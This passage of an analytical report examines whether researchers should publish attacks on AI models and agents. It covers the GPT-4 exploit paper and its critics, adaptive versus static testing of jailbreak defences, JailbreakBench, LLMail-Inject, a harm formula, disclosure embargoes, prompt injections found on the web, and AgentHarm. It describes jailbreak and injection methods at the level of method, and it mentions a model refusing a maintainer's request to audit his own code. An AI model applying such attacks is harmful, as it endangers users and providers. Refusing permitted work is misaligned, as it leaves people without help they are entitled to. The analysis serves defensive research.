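Had these 54 papers gone to the 2026 conferences, most would have broken the rules. Only 37% had the separate ethics section that USENIX and S&P require of everyone. This is a weak test of the rules themselves, because most of the papers predate them. Also, only two of the 35 papers from the Scopus search appeared at any of the six conferences, one at USENIX in 2024 and one at ASIACCS in 2025. The audit therefore mostly describes work from other conferences, journals and preprint sites. (The preprints tended to discuss ethics more than the peer-reviewed papers, but the samples are too small to be sure of a difference.)

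The audit also covers only what the papers report, so it would miss a team that emailed a provider about a bypass but didn't mention it. Happe and Cito call their finding a reporting gap, not an accusation. They and their colleagues wrote five of the 54 papers, so they have an interest in the result, but some of their criticism also applies to their own work. Finally, their criteria exclude benchmarks such as b3 and studies of attacks on agents, such as *Voluntary Servitude*. Researchers who hijack agents may well behave differently, since they are more likely to find a flaw in a particular vendor's product.

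Happe and Cito doubt that the new rules will close the gap, because authors can satisfy most of them by describing stakeholders and harms without preventing any. USENIX, for example, lets authors list a harm as unmitigated. They would have conferences ask what concrete steps prevent misuse and how much harm the authors accept. Their checklist repeats the existing requirements, from a separate ethics section to coordinated disclosure, and adds four:

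- Explain how better models would change the analysis of harms.
- Consult an ethics board if the agent reaches its target over the public internet, even when the target is a dedicated test system, because an accident could affect someone else.
- Report safeguard bypasses to the model's provider.
- Tell defenders how to protect themselves against the tool.

Their comparison covers the conferences' ethics rules but not their open-science rules, which may change behaviour more. Anyone who submits a paper on an offensive agent to USENIX or CCS must now address the agent's release, which 43% of these papers did not mention. ACM ASIACCS's 2027 *Call for Papers* also adds an open-science appendix. But authors have to give reasons only if they withhold their code, so the easiest way to comply is to publish it.

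## What does withholding cost other researchers?

In April 2024, four researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign reported that an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4 had broken into real software without human help. They described the agent in outline but did not publish its instructions, code or run records. Other security specialists doubted the claim but could not check it from the paper.

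### An agent that nobody else could run

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) tested the agent on 15 "one-day" flaws, which are already public but which some users haven't patched. Fourteen came from the CVE catalogue and one from an academic paper. The researchers rebuilt each vulnerable program in a sandbox and gave the agent a browser, a terminal, a code interpreter, web search results and the flaw's CVE description. The whole agent took 91 lines of code, and its 1,056-token prompt encouraged the model to be creative and not give up.

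GPT-4 had five tries at each flaw, and the researchers judged the results by hand. It exploited 13 of the 15 flaws at least once, which is the 87% reported in the paper's abstract, and succeeded in 40% of all runs. Nine other models and two open-source vulnerability scanners exploited none. When the researchers removed the CVE descriptions, GPT-4 exploited only one flaw (7%), although it correctly identified five.

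Fang and colleagues told OpenAI about the results before publishing, and OpenAI asked them not to release their prompts to the public. The researchers offered to share the prompts on request.

### Rohlf's objection

The security researcher Chris Rohlf replied on 21 April in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Rohlf, 2024), reporting that he had found public exploits for 11 of the flaws. Most were a few lines long, and each was linked from the flaw's entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database. The agent could search the web, so it might have found these exploits and run them. He thought the paper showed that GPT-4 could serve as an "intelligent scanner and crawler", which is useful but much less alarming than a model that works out attacks for itself.

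Fang and colleagues had guarded against a related problem, memorisation. Eleven of their 15 flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended, so the model couldn't have memorised those. But a model that can search the web doesn't need to memorise them. At least seven of Rohlf's 11 flaws with public exploits must also be among the 11 that GPT-4 couldn't have memorised, but the two lists aren't identical.

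Retrieval probably doesn't explain all of the agent's successes either. The agent succeeded on 13 flaws and Rohlf found exploits for 11, so at least two successes were on flaws for which he found none. He also tried GPT-4 on one flaw with only the description, and it failed because the description left out a detail that the public exploits included. One improvised test on one flaw doesn't show much about the other 14.

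A list of the web pages the agent opened would have settled most of this dispute. If the agent had visited the page with the exploit before each success, Rohlf was right. The list would have given attackers almost nothing new, since every page on it was already public. OpenAI's request covered the prompts, and the ethics statement gives no separate reason for withholding the logs.

The logs would have settled other doubts too. Gregory (2024) interviewed Shanchieh Yang of the Rochester Institute of Technology, who wondered whether the researchers really meant that no human had intervened. Alex Bazhaniuk, chief technology officer of the security company Eclypsium, told The Stack, a technology news site, that the paper "shows no real evidence". TechSpot's *GPT-4 can exploit zero-day security vulnerabilities all by itself* reported that the agent needed the CVE description and information from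 links in it. That would fit Rohlf's explanation, but it is a journalist's summary and the paper doesn't confirm it.

The paper's cost comparison depends on the same missing fact. Fang and colleagues estimated that their agent cost $8.80 per successful exploit, against $25 for half an hour of an expert's time. If a working exploit could be found by following one link, an expert would have needed less than half an hour.

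Fang and colleagues had run into this problem themselves when comparing their hacking agent with one built by Mary Phuong and colleagues. Phuong's agent seemed to perform much worse, and Fang's team wrote that the difference was hard to understand because Phuong's team hadn't released the details. They guessed that it was largely due to the prompt. If so, the prompt was also the most important part of their own agent, and they withheld it.

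The 87% figure spread without the doubts about it. Dark Reading's *GPT-4 Can Exploit Most Vulns Just by Reading Threat Advisories* (2024) reported that such agents could exploit "most public vulnerabilities", based on 15 vulnerabilities that the team had chosen partly because it could reproduce them. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) still cited the figure as evidence of a qualitative shift in what attackers can automate.

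### What later work settled

The Stack messaged the paper's lead author and got no answer. The group's next paper comes closest to a reply. It doesn't mention Rohlf, but it removes the feature he objected to. In *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2024) built a team of GPT-4 agents in which a planner explores a website and sends specialists to attack it. They gave the agents no description of the flaw and checked by hand that none of them searched for it. A "zero-day" flaw is usually one the vendor doesn't know about, but here the flaws were public and only the agents weren't told about them. The agents exploited 42% of 14 web flaws within five tries, and 18% of single runs succeeded.

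So GPT-4 could sometimes exploit a flaw without looking it up, which counts against Rohlf's broader view of the model but doesn't show what the 2024 agent had done. The new paper also leaves some doubt, because each specialist received five or six documents that the researchers had collected from the web. Without them, the success rate within five tries was 20% lower. The documents were probably general guides to a type of attack, since each specialist handled one type. But the paper describes them as relevant to "the specific vulnerability at hand", and readers can't open them to check what that means. As before, the group withheld its code and prompts because OpenAI asked it to.

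Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025) released *CVE-Bench*, a public benchmark of 40 critical flaws in web applications. Anyone can run the flaws in isolation, and a program automatically checks whether an attack has worked. Setting up and exploiting each flaw took the group between 5 and 24 hours, or 200 to 960 hours for all 40. Every other laboratory would have had to repeat that work if the group had kept the benchmark private.

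Using GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, the best agents exploited 13% of the flaws without a description. For agents that had the description, the paper gives 13% in its introduction and 25% in its results. The inconsistency is embarrassing, but readers can download the benchmark and run it themselves, which they can't do for the 87% result. Zhu and colleagues didn't run the old 91-line agent on the new benchmark, so CVE-Bench neither confirms nor refutes the 2024 result.

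Other researchers have since found faults in the original version of CVE-Bench that made some results invalid. *CyberEvolver* (2026), a paper on hacking agents that revise themselves, describes these faults and uses a corrected version. It also cites the 90% score that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, though OpenAI used only 34 of the 40 tasks and perhaps different settings.

By then there was better evidence that models can write exploits. Heelan (2026), in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, had models attack a flaw in QuickJS, a program that runs JavaScript. His own agent had found the flaw, so the models had no public exploit to copy. Anthropic gave its own model, Claude Mythos Preview, 18 recent security patches for the Firefox browser, and the model built eight working exploits. *ExploitGym*, another packaged set of flaws, reports 157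 working exploits by the same model.

The 2024 paper may therefore have been premature rather than wrong, but the 87% figure isn't a reliable baseline for measuring how quickly this ability grew.

### Three reasons to want an attack

Researchers ask for one another's attacks for different reasons, and each reason calls for different material.

| What the researcher wants to do | What she needs most | What won't do on its own |
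|---|---|---|
| Check a reported result | Transcripts, the scoring rule, the model version and settings | The prompt |
| Compare two attacks fairly | A shared test harness, and code that can run each attack on the same target | Success rates from two separate papers |
| Test a new defence | An attack generator, or skilled people, aimed at the defended system | A list of old prompts |

Transcripts are the most useful material for checking a result because they record what happened. A sceptic who has only the prompt has to rerun the experiment, which may be impossible once the vendor has changed or retired the model. In the 2024 case, the researchers could have removed the prompt from the transcripts and left in the agent's searches and commands.

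Comparing attacks fairly requires details that seldom fit in an abstract. Marta's researcher reached a 60% success rate after trying several thousand variants of her paragraph. If a rival reaches 50% in twenty tries, his method may well be better. The two may also define success differently. In CVE-Bench, an agent succeeds if it achieves any of eight goals, such as reading a secret table in a database, even if it exploits a different flaw from the one described. Stricter criteria would have produced lower scores for the same runs.

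When a model is the judge, the choice of model matters too. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) compares six automatic judges with the majority vote of three human experts on 100 prompts and responses. Researchers who use different judges may disagree about how well the same jailbreak works, so a fair comparison needs the same judge as well as the same targets, goals and number of tries.

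### Why old prompts make a defence look strong

The easiest way to test a new defence is to collect prompts that worked in the past and count how many still work. This is a static test, whereas an adaptive test uses attacks designed to get past that defence.

Write *s*(*a*, *D*) for the success rate of attack *a* against defence *D*, and *L* for the list of old prompts. A static test measures

average of *s*(*a*, *D*) over all *a* in *L*.

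A real attacker has no reason to use an average prompt. He looks for the best one he can find, so the danger he poses is closer to

maximum of *s*(*a*, *D*) over all *a* he could find.

An attacker who also has the old prompts can succeed at least as often as those prompts do on average, so a static test gives a minimum for the true success rate. If 40% of the old prompts still work, the defence is poor, but if only 1% work, the defence may be excellent or may only be good at stopping those prompts.

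The second possibility is common because the old prompts beat earlier systems but weren't written to attack the new defence, whose designers may have trained it on them or on similar prompts. Kanwat's retrained guard, for example, stopped nearly all of the attack families he tested but failed against a search program aimed at it.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, adapting their methods to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

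An adaptive test also gives only a minimum for how often attacks can succeed, since a better attacker might have succeeded more often. When a defence survives such a test, the strength of the evidence depends largely on how hard the testers tried to break it, so a paper should report how many attempts they made and what they knew.

### Prompts or the generator?

A generator of attack prompts is usually more useful for testing a defence than the prompts it has already produced, because a defender can run it against her new system to find new ones. The search can be quick and cheap. Robey's dissertation covers PAIR, a method in which one model writes jailbreaks for another. PAIR found a successful jailbreak in 34 seconds on average, at a cost of about three cents.

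This makes some researchers' choices look more sensible. Owiredu-Ashley and Guo et al. withheld their prompts but released the tools that generate them, so other researchers still have the more useful half. Szczepaniak et al. also withheld their generator, which hinders defenders more.

An adaptive test, however, needs a generator that can try an attack and use the defended system's response to choose the next one. The generator that Szczepaniak and colleagues built can't do this. It works from fixed lists, so it won't adjust to a new defence unless someone rewrites them.

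Old prompts are still useful for retesting a system after a patch and for training detectors. They also make a good first test, because a defence that fails against last year's prompts doesn't need a test that takes more work. If a researcher has described her method well, a defender can build a generator from the description, though this takes some weeks and the result may be worse than the original.

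### Two public collections

JailbreakBench is the best-known attempt to standardize jailbreak research. Chao, Debenedetti, Robey and colleagues released it in 2024 with 100 kinds of misuse to test, in ten categories, a standard scoring method, a public leaderboard and a growing collection of jailbreak prompts. They complained that earlier papers measured cost and success in ways that could not be compared, and that many papers could not be reproduced because the researchers withheld the prompts, kept the code closed or relied on commercial models that keep changing.

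The researchers gave three reasons for publishing the jailbreak prompts. The code for most of these attacks was already public, so attackers could make their own prompts. The harmful information that a jailbroken model provides was already on the web. Public prompts would also help developers train safer models and design defences. The researchers shared the prompts with leading AI companies before release.

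The point about the web works fairly well for a chatbot, which mostly repeats or rearranges what it has read, but it doesn't apply to agents. The injection gets the attacker Marta's invoice, which was never on the web. Someone who wants to publish agent attacks has to rely on the other two reasons.

JailbreakBench first tested defences statically, by replaying prompts that had worked on undefended models. Researchers can use its prompts to check and compare results, and to show that a defence is weak. To show that a defence is strong, a researcher has to design a new attack against it and run that attack with the benchmark's shared goals and scoring.

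*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to what agent researchers need. It describes a public contest in which 839 people emailed a simulated assistant, trying to make it send a message that its user hadn't asked for. Contestants could see how each attempt had fared and try again, so they were adapting to the defences. Microsoft and its partners released all 208,095 different attacks, including the successful ones, and the code that ran the contest.

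The contestants faced several kinds of defence:

- marking the text of incoming emails so that the model treats it as data
- a trained classifier that looks for injections
- a second model acting as a judge
- a detector that reads the assistant's internal activity for signs that it has drifted from the user's task

Some levels combined all four defenses. The dataset records how far each attack got, for example whether it evaded the detector but failed to trigger the email tool. A designer can therefore see which layer stopped an attack, which a single success rate would not show.

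The LLMail-Inject contest was about the same size as the game behind b3, but its organisers published their best attacks, while the b3 researchers kept theirs private. A developer can now train on every attack from the contest, so a good score against them proves little about a new defence. The attacks also targeted 2024 models. The contest code should stay useful for longer, because another laboratory can put its own defence into the simulated assistant and invite people to attack it.

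### Does "available on request" work?

When researchers withhold an attack, many promise to share it with anyone who has a good reason to ask. Fang and colleagues did so in 2024, and Owiredu-Ashley and the *Voluntary Servitude* team have done so since. Researchers in other fields have made the same promise about their data and code for decades, and several studies have tested whether they keep it by requesting the materials.

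| Study | What they asked for | What they got |
|---|---|---|
| Collberg and Proebsting (2016), *Repeatability in Computer Systems Research* | Code for more than 250 computing papers that they couldn't find online | Code for about a third |
| Stodden, Seiler and Ma (2018), *An Empirical Analysis of Journal Policy Effectiveness for Computational Reproducibility* | Data and code behind 204 papers in *Science*, which required authors to share on request | Material for 44% |
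| Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak (2022), *Many Researchers Were Not Compliant with Their Published Data Sharing Statement* | Data behind 1,792 biomedical papers that promised it on request | Replies from 14%, data from about 7% |

Collberg and Proebsting's sample is the closest match because it included papers from ACM CCS, one of the security conferences whose rules appear in the previous section. The biomedical figure may be low for reasons that don't apply to attack prompts, such as patient privacy and the work of preparing large files. A list of prompts is small and easy to send. But a researcher who fears misuse has a legitimate reason to ignore a stranger's email, and may struggle to tell a careful sceptic from a criminal. Probably no more than half of such requests succeed.

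The promise also becomes harder to keep with time. Vines and colleagues (2014), in *The Availability of Research Data Declines Rapidly with Article Age*, asked for the data behind 516 biology papers that were 2 to 22 years old. With each year of a paper's age, the odds that its data still existed fell by 17%, and the odds of finding a working email address for an author fell by 7%.

Sharing on request also lets authors choose who checks their work. They may answer colleagues they know and put off a critic without formally refusing anyone. Even authors who share willingly may not have offered what a checker needs. Fang and colleagues offered their prompt, but a sceptic who received it would still not have known which web pages the agent had opened.

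## Does withholding keep an attack from people who would misuse it?

Researchers who withhold an attack make other researchers' work harder, and they justify this by the misuse they expect to prevent. They can easily overestimate that misuse, because some attackers would have found the attack without help. The harm of publishing an attack includes only the damage that would not have happened otherwise.

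### Harm as a difference

A rough formula for that difference is

*H* = *N* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *L* × *T*

*N* is the number of attackers who would use the released material. In a given month, each has a chance *p*₁ of succeeding with the material and *p*₀ of succeeding without it. *L* is the average loss per success, and *T* is the number of months before defences adapt.

An attack success rate from a paper isn't the same as *p*₁. The researcher's best paragraph succeeded in 60 of 100 runs, but in every run the assistant had already opened the hostile page. A real attacker first has to get an assistant that can also send email to open his page, so his monthly chance of success is much lower. The success rate also gives no information about *p*₀.

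Suppose the researcher estimates the harm of releasing three of her items, assuming each successful attack causes a loss of €500. All the numbers here are imaginary.

| Item | Attackers who would use it | Monthly chance of success without it | Monthly chance with it | Months until defences adapt | Harm of release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample payload | 200 | 2% | 3% | 1 | €1,000 |
| Full set of successful prompts | 200 | 2% | 22% | 2 | €40,000 |
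| Attack generator | 50 | 10% | 40% | 12 | €90,000 |

Anyone can paste a prompt into a web page, so more people could use the sample or the full set of prompts than could run the generator. The sample is the researcher's weak first paragraph and hardly helps them. The full set helps a great deal, but the vendor can also download it and train a filter on it. People who could run the generator are skilled enough to have some success without it, but it still does the most harm because it keeps producing new prompts after the vendor has blocked the old ones.

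That last figure depends heavily on whether the vendor can fix the flaw. If the vendor adopts her remedy within a month, which stops the assistant from sending email after it reads an unknown page, the generator's harm falls from €90,000 to €7,500.

### When rediscovery is cheap

Now suppose that her paper explains the method and that an attacker's coding agent can turn it into working prompts. The 200 attackers could then succeed 17% of the time without her full set of prompts. Releasing the set would raise their chance by five percentage points, so the harm added by release would fall from €40,000 to €10,000.

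Withholding prevents the loss that a release would cause, so its benefit also falls to €10,000. Other researchers can also rebuild the prompts, so withholding hinders them less than before, although they still can't check the original results.

Rediscovery can also limit how long a release matters. If a criminal group would have built and shared an equally good generator after three months, her release matters only during those three months, and the harm falls from €90,000 to €22,500.

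The attack is still just as dangerous. With a 17% chance of success, the 200 attackers cause €34,000 of losses in two months whatever she decides. A release may do little additional harm because the situation is already bad.

The formula also leaves out what defenders gain. Suppose another 30 attackers secretly have equally good prompts, and publication embarrasses the vendor into fixing the assistant two months sooner. That prevents €6,600 in losses, which offsets most of the harm if publication causes €10,000 of it, but little if it causes €40,000. The old argument for full disclosure is therefore strongest when many attackers already know the attack.

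### Shevlane and Dafoe on patches and locks

In February 2019, OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, a model that writes text, and called its staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Critics used arguments from software security, saying that malicious people could build their own model and that defenders needed to study the threat. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and published their version to show how easy it was to rebuild.

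Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, objected that both sides had borrowed these ideas from software security, where defences are unusually good. Vendors can often patch a software flaw within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. In other fields, publication may help attackers more than defenders. In 2003, for example, a researcher explained how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system, building by building.

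They ask whether attackers and defenders would have got the knowledge anyway, and whether each group can use it. They argue that publication most helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Releasing something easier to use extends the zone to less skilled people, which is why the imaginary prompt set has four times as many users as the generator. For defenders, they also ask whether a good solution exists and what it would take to spread it.

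Researchers often justify publishing by saying that another team will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe would disregard this argument, because if every team used it, all of them would publish. They suggest asking, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" In the formula, *p*₀ would then include what attackers can discover or share among themselves, but not what they might learn from other researchers.

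They argue tentatively that publishing AI research will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits, which are hard to change. They cite criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone, exploiting the way people recognise one another by voice, which nobody can patch.

Their conclusion covers only security, so the wider benefits of open science could still outweigh the harm. They also had text and speech generators in mind, and the weaknesses that attacks on agents exploit fall somewhere between software flaws and locks in how easily they can be fixed. The vendors patched Meged's findings much as they would any software flaw. A company that hosts its own model can update it for every customer at once, but the update usually makes an injection less likely to succeed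 without stopping it. If the model is free to download, copies people already have stay unchanged. Following written instructions, like recognising voices, is also too useful to give up.

### Evidence from software in 2026

Shevlane and Dafoe thought attackers would often find software flaws on their own, and LLMs have since made this easier. The 90-day wait before disclosing a flaw, which Project Zero did most to establish, assumes that few other people will find it and that attackers need days or weeks to turn a patch into an exploit. Himanshu Anand, a firewall analyst at Cloudflare, declares the policy finished in the abstract for his talk *The 90 day disclosure policy is dead*.

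The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* recounts cases that Anand offers against both assumptions. In April he reported a flaw that let customers of an online shop complete purchases without paying, and the company replied that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. Later, with an LLM's help, he turned a published security fix for React, a popular tool for building websites, into a working exploit in 30 minutes.

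Both cases are anecdotes from one experienced researcher. He doesn't name the shop, and his React exploit could only take an application offline. The eleven honest reports show that the first finder could not have kept the flaw secret, but not how many criminals had found it.

His third case is "Dirty Frag", a pair of flaws that let an ordinary user of a Linux computer take complete control of it. Hyunwoo Kim discovered the flaws and reported them privately on 30 April. On 7 May he agreed a five-day embargo with the organisations that distribute Linux, but within hours somebody else published an exploit. The Record's *Dirty Frag Linux kernel hit by second major bug* reports that Kim then released his own exploit at the maintainers' request, although no patch existed. Microsoft confirmed real attacks within 24 hours. Infosecurity Magazine's *Rushed Patches Follow Broken Embargo on New Linux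 Kernel Vulnerabilities* describes the hurried repairs.

The Decoder attributes the broken embargo to people who had discovered the same kind of flaw independently. SiCk (2026), who developed one public exploit, gives a different account in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*, a message to a security mailing list. He says he worked from a fix that Linux developers had already posted publicly. Another security researcher had pointed out that the fix resembled the repair of a serious flaw from the week before. SiCk says he had no contact with anyone in the embargo and didn't know the planned disclosure date. His message doesn't mention using an LLM.

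His exploit may not be the one that ended the embargo, since The Record says nobody knows who the third party was. But if his account is right, Dirty Frag is weak evidence that AI makes secrets impossible to keep, because the developers had published the fix and a skilled reader could work out the flaw from it, even though they kept the explanation private. OpenAI's early fix for McDonald and Bar Or's attack carried a similar risk.

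### A rumour and ten minutes

A maintainer's account from August suggests that even less information may be enough. In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Madhavapeddy (2026) describes a flaw in cohttp, a library for building web servers that he helps maintain. The flaw, which he learned about from a private report, let outsiders request files they shouldn't have been able to reach. Before studying the proposed fix, he asked an AI agent to look for problems of that general kind in the affected code.

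Anthropic's Claude Fable refused, so he switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro, which found several related flaws. His agent then wrote an exploit for a test server in under a minute. When he posted the fix publicly for comment, attempts at the same type of attack reached his website within about ten minutes. He concludes that automated systems monitor public code repositories, and that embargoes no longer delay attackers much.

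The first half of his account is stronger evidence than the second, because he ran the agent himself. But he told it which code to examine, and an outsider who has heard a vague rumour may not know where to look. The second half could be a coincidence, because automated scanners constantly try common attacks on websites, and requests for forbidden files are among the most common.

Madhavapeddy also cites attackers who tried to exploit one flaw nine hours after its advisory came out, without any public proof of concept, and another flaw after twenty hours. The University of Illinois agent he cites did much better when it had a description of each flaw, but this is weaker evidence because, as Rohlf objected, the description may only have led the agent to somebody else's finished exploit.

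Other maintainers report the same pressure. Willison quotes Nick Craig-Wood of the file-copying program rclone, who received about 20 security reports in the project's first ten years and more than 40 in one month of 2026. About three-quarters of them contained something worth looking at.

In April, Jeremy Stanley told other open-source maintainers that he was tempted to treat any flaw found with an LLM as trivially discoverable and drop the embargo. Dahlman (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, replied that whether a flaw is trivial to discover depends on how it was found. A small model on a desktop computer might find one flaw, while another might turn up only after Anthropic has spent tens of thousands of dollars on computing. He added that dropping an embargo doesn't produce a fix any sooner and that the interruption may slow maintainers down.

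Dahlman's distinction would improve most arguments about withholding. A researcher could help readers estimate *p*₀ by reporting how much computing and how many working hours the discovery took. Marta's researcher needed several thousand attempts to refine her paragraph, but if each attempt cost a fraction of a cent, it wouldn't be expensive to rediscover.

### What publication did to attacks on software

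Older studies measured how attacks change after disclosure, although all of them predate LLM agents. In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitraş (2012) searched records from 11 million computers and identified 18 flaws that attackers had used before anyone disclosed them. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000. This before-and-after comparison doesn't separate the effect of announcing a flaw from the effect of releasing code that exploits it.

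*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compares fully disclosed flaws with flaws disclosed through more limited channels. After full disclosure, the first attack came sooner and attacks spread to more targets, but the total volume of attacks was about the same. Publication seems to have let attackers start sooner on flaws they would have exploited anyway, which matters most when users can't patch quickly.

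Releasing a fix can also lead to attacks. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?*, found that attacks spiked and then declined when a vendor patched a previously undisclosed flaw. SiCk's account of Dirty Frag, twenty years later, describes the same pattern.

### Can an agent rebuild an attack from a paper?

These findings apply only partly to prompts. An agent looking for a software flaw can often read the program's code and test exploits in private, but an attacker refining a prompt for a hosted model has to send each attempt to the company that runs it, which can notice and close the account. The attacker can practise on a downloaded model, but the prompt may not work on the real target.

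But a research paper contains much more than a rumour. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), a different team from the Illinois researchers, tested how well published jailbreaks can be rebuilt from their papers alone. They built a system of three AI agents. One reads the paper and writes a plan, another writes the code, and a third checks the code against the plan and returns it for correction. The system then runs the attack under the paper's original conditions.

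Agents rebuilt 30 published attacks from the papers describing them, taking 28 minutes each on average. The rebuilt attacks' success rates were, on average, within six percentage points of the published figures. For 22 of the attacks, the agents could also read the original researchers' code. They rebuilt the other eight from the paper alone, and those succeeded 86% of the time on average, compared with 90% in the papers.

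In a second test, the team rebuilt five attacks that had public code, once from the text alone and once with the code. Average success was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it. The code added only about five percentage points for two of the simpler attacks but 49 for the most elaborate one, which has many settings that a short description leaves out. Withholding code therefore gives some protection for complicated attacks but very little for simple ones.

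This doesn't settle whether withholding *prompts* works, because many of the papers print their prompt templates and the planning agent copied them word for word. If Marta's researcher leaves her prompts out, an agent would have to write its own from her description and then refine them, which Fang, Zheng and colleagues didn't test. The best evidence is still the experiment by Ye and colleagues, in which a model given only the style to imitate wrote injections in a single attempt, and most of them worked. But that experiment covered only one kind of attack, which was unusually easy to describe.

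### How fast prompts age

A software exploit stops working on each computer when its owner installs the patch, while attack prompts become less effective as companies replace their models, whether or not anyone has reported them. The faster an attack loses its effect, the more of the harm a researcher can prevent by waiting to publish.

*Jailbreak Foundry* gives a rough measure of how well attacks carry over to newer models. It ran 30 attacks, dating from late 2023 to late 2025, on ten models. Most of the attacks' designers had tested them on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. On average, the attacks succeeded in 74.5% of attempts against GPT-4o, 29.5% against the newer GPT-5.1, and 9% against gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI.

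The best attack matters more than the average, as in tests of a defence. One of the old attacks still succeeded 94% of the time on GPT-5.1, and another reached 82% on gpt-oss-120b. Some newer models also resist no better than old ones. The attacks succeeded 71% of the time on Qwen3-14B, an open model that Alibaba released in 2025. All these models now have stronger successors, so the rates are weak evidence of how well the latest products resist the attacks.

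An injection that needs no trick wording may keep working for longer. AI Now's files, for example, worked unchanged on newer models than the one the researchers were targeting. The fake reviews in *Voluntary Servitude* contain only claims that a sensible reader might also believe. Replacing the model weakens such attacks only if the new one is better at evaluating evidence.

### Injections on the live web

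If attackers copied published injections on a large scale, some of the copies should be visible on public websites. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari et al. (2026) looked for them by searching 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as commands to disregard earlier instructions. They added results from two search engines that scan internet-connected machines, then checked the matches to exclude tutorials and news articles.

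They confirmed 15,387 injections. That sounds like a lot, but in the web archive only 285 of 24.8 million sites had one, or about one site in 87,000. Many of the injections are also harmless or defensive:

| Apparent purpose (an injection can have several) | Number |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is a bot | 3,096 |
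| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 |
| Steal information | 13 |

Site operators had placed 78% of the injections themselves, often to interfere with the automated programs that collect their pages. Of the 13 injections meant to extract information, nine targeted the system's hidden instructions and four targeted other secrets. When the researchers tried injections on 13 models, the models followed them at most 8% of the time, and around 1% or less when given the page with its structure intact.

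Fifty-four templates account for 95% of the injections, and one template appears on 1,018 different sites, so the people who write injections seem to copy more often than they write their own. Much of the repetition is within individual sites, though. Four of the ten most common templates each appear on only one site, which uses the same text on hundreds of pages.

The survey can't show whether the copying began with research papers. Khodayari and colleagues took their search phrases from published attacks, so anything they found was bound to resemble one. They would also have missed injections with unfamiliar wording, including most fake reviews and many optimised prompts. The search didn't cover private email or shared documents, where a thief who wants someone's invoices might prefer to plant an injection. The results support the narrower conclusion that in late 2025, crude and widely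 known injections were rarely used for theft on the public web.

Evidence about criminals who reuse published jailbreaks is even harder to collect. Unlike a criminal who runs an exploitation toolkit, one who pastes a jailbreak from a paper into a chatbot leaves no trace on a victim's computer, but the company that hosts the model has a record of the prompt. Anthropic, OpenAI or Google could search its logs for every prompt in a public collection such as JailbreakBench and count the accounts that used each one before and after its release. It could then do the same for prompts that researchers had reported privately and never published. If the private prompts appeared almost as often, attackers were finding them without help from a publication.

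## How do fictional scenarios limit harm, and what do they leave open?

A researcher can prevent some harm before she decides what to publish, by testing her attack on invented people and companies. Because Marta and her guests are fictional, the researcher's several thousand attempts never expose a real guest's invoice. But an attacker could still use the paragraph the researcher ends up with on a real guesthouse.

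Invented elements protect bystanders during the test much better than they protect the public after publication.

| What is invented | Harm it prevents during the test | Harm it prevents after publication | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| The victim | Nobody loses money or privacy | Readers don't learn of a real person or business to attack | Someone uses the same attack on a real victim |
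| Data and credentials | No real record leaks and no real account opens | Other researchers can share the dataset without exposing anyone | An agent gives away real secrets in the same way |
| Tools | No email goes out and no money moves | Almost none | A prompt that works on the fake email tool also works on a real one |
| The harmful goal | A successful attack does something harmless | Readers don't learn how to commit the real offence | An attacker puts his own goal into the same wording |
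| The whole organisation | The test involves no real company's staff or systems | No real company's weaknesses become public | The agent reaches a real company, if the test has a way out |

In AI Now's public files, for example, the program is harmless but the injected text is the original.

### Fake tools: AgentHarm

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) measures how often agents carry out openly malicious requests from their own users. It contains 110 tasks in 11 categories, such as fraud and harassment, with four versions of each task. In one task, the user asks the agent to find a forger and order a fake passport. The agent has a search tool, a browser and an email tool, but none of them connects to anything. Each is a short function that returns text the researchers prepared, so the search tool returns invented sites and the email tool returns a confirmation that a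 message was sent. A program checks whether the agent used the right tools in the right order and emailed the right address. A language model judges only narrow points, such as whether the email asks for a passport.

This makes the benchmark safe and cheap to run. Andriushchenko and colleagues concede that it also makes the tasks easier and less realistic, so a high score mainly shows that a model is willing to help with a crime and is much weaker evidence that it could carry one out.

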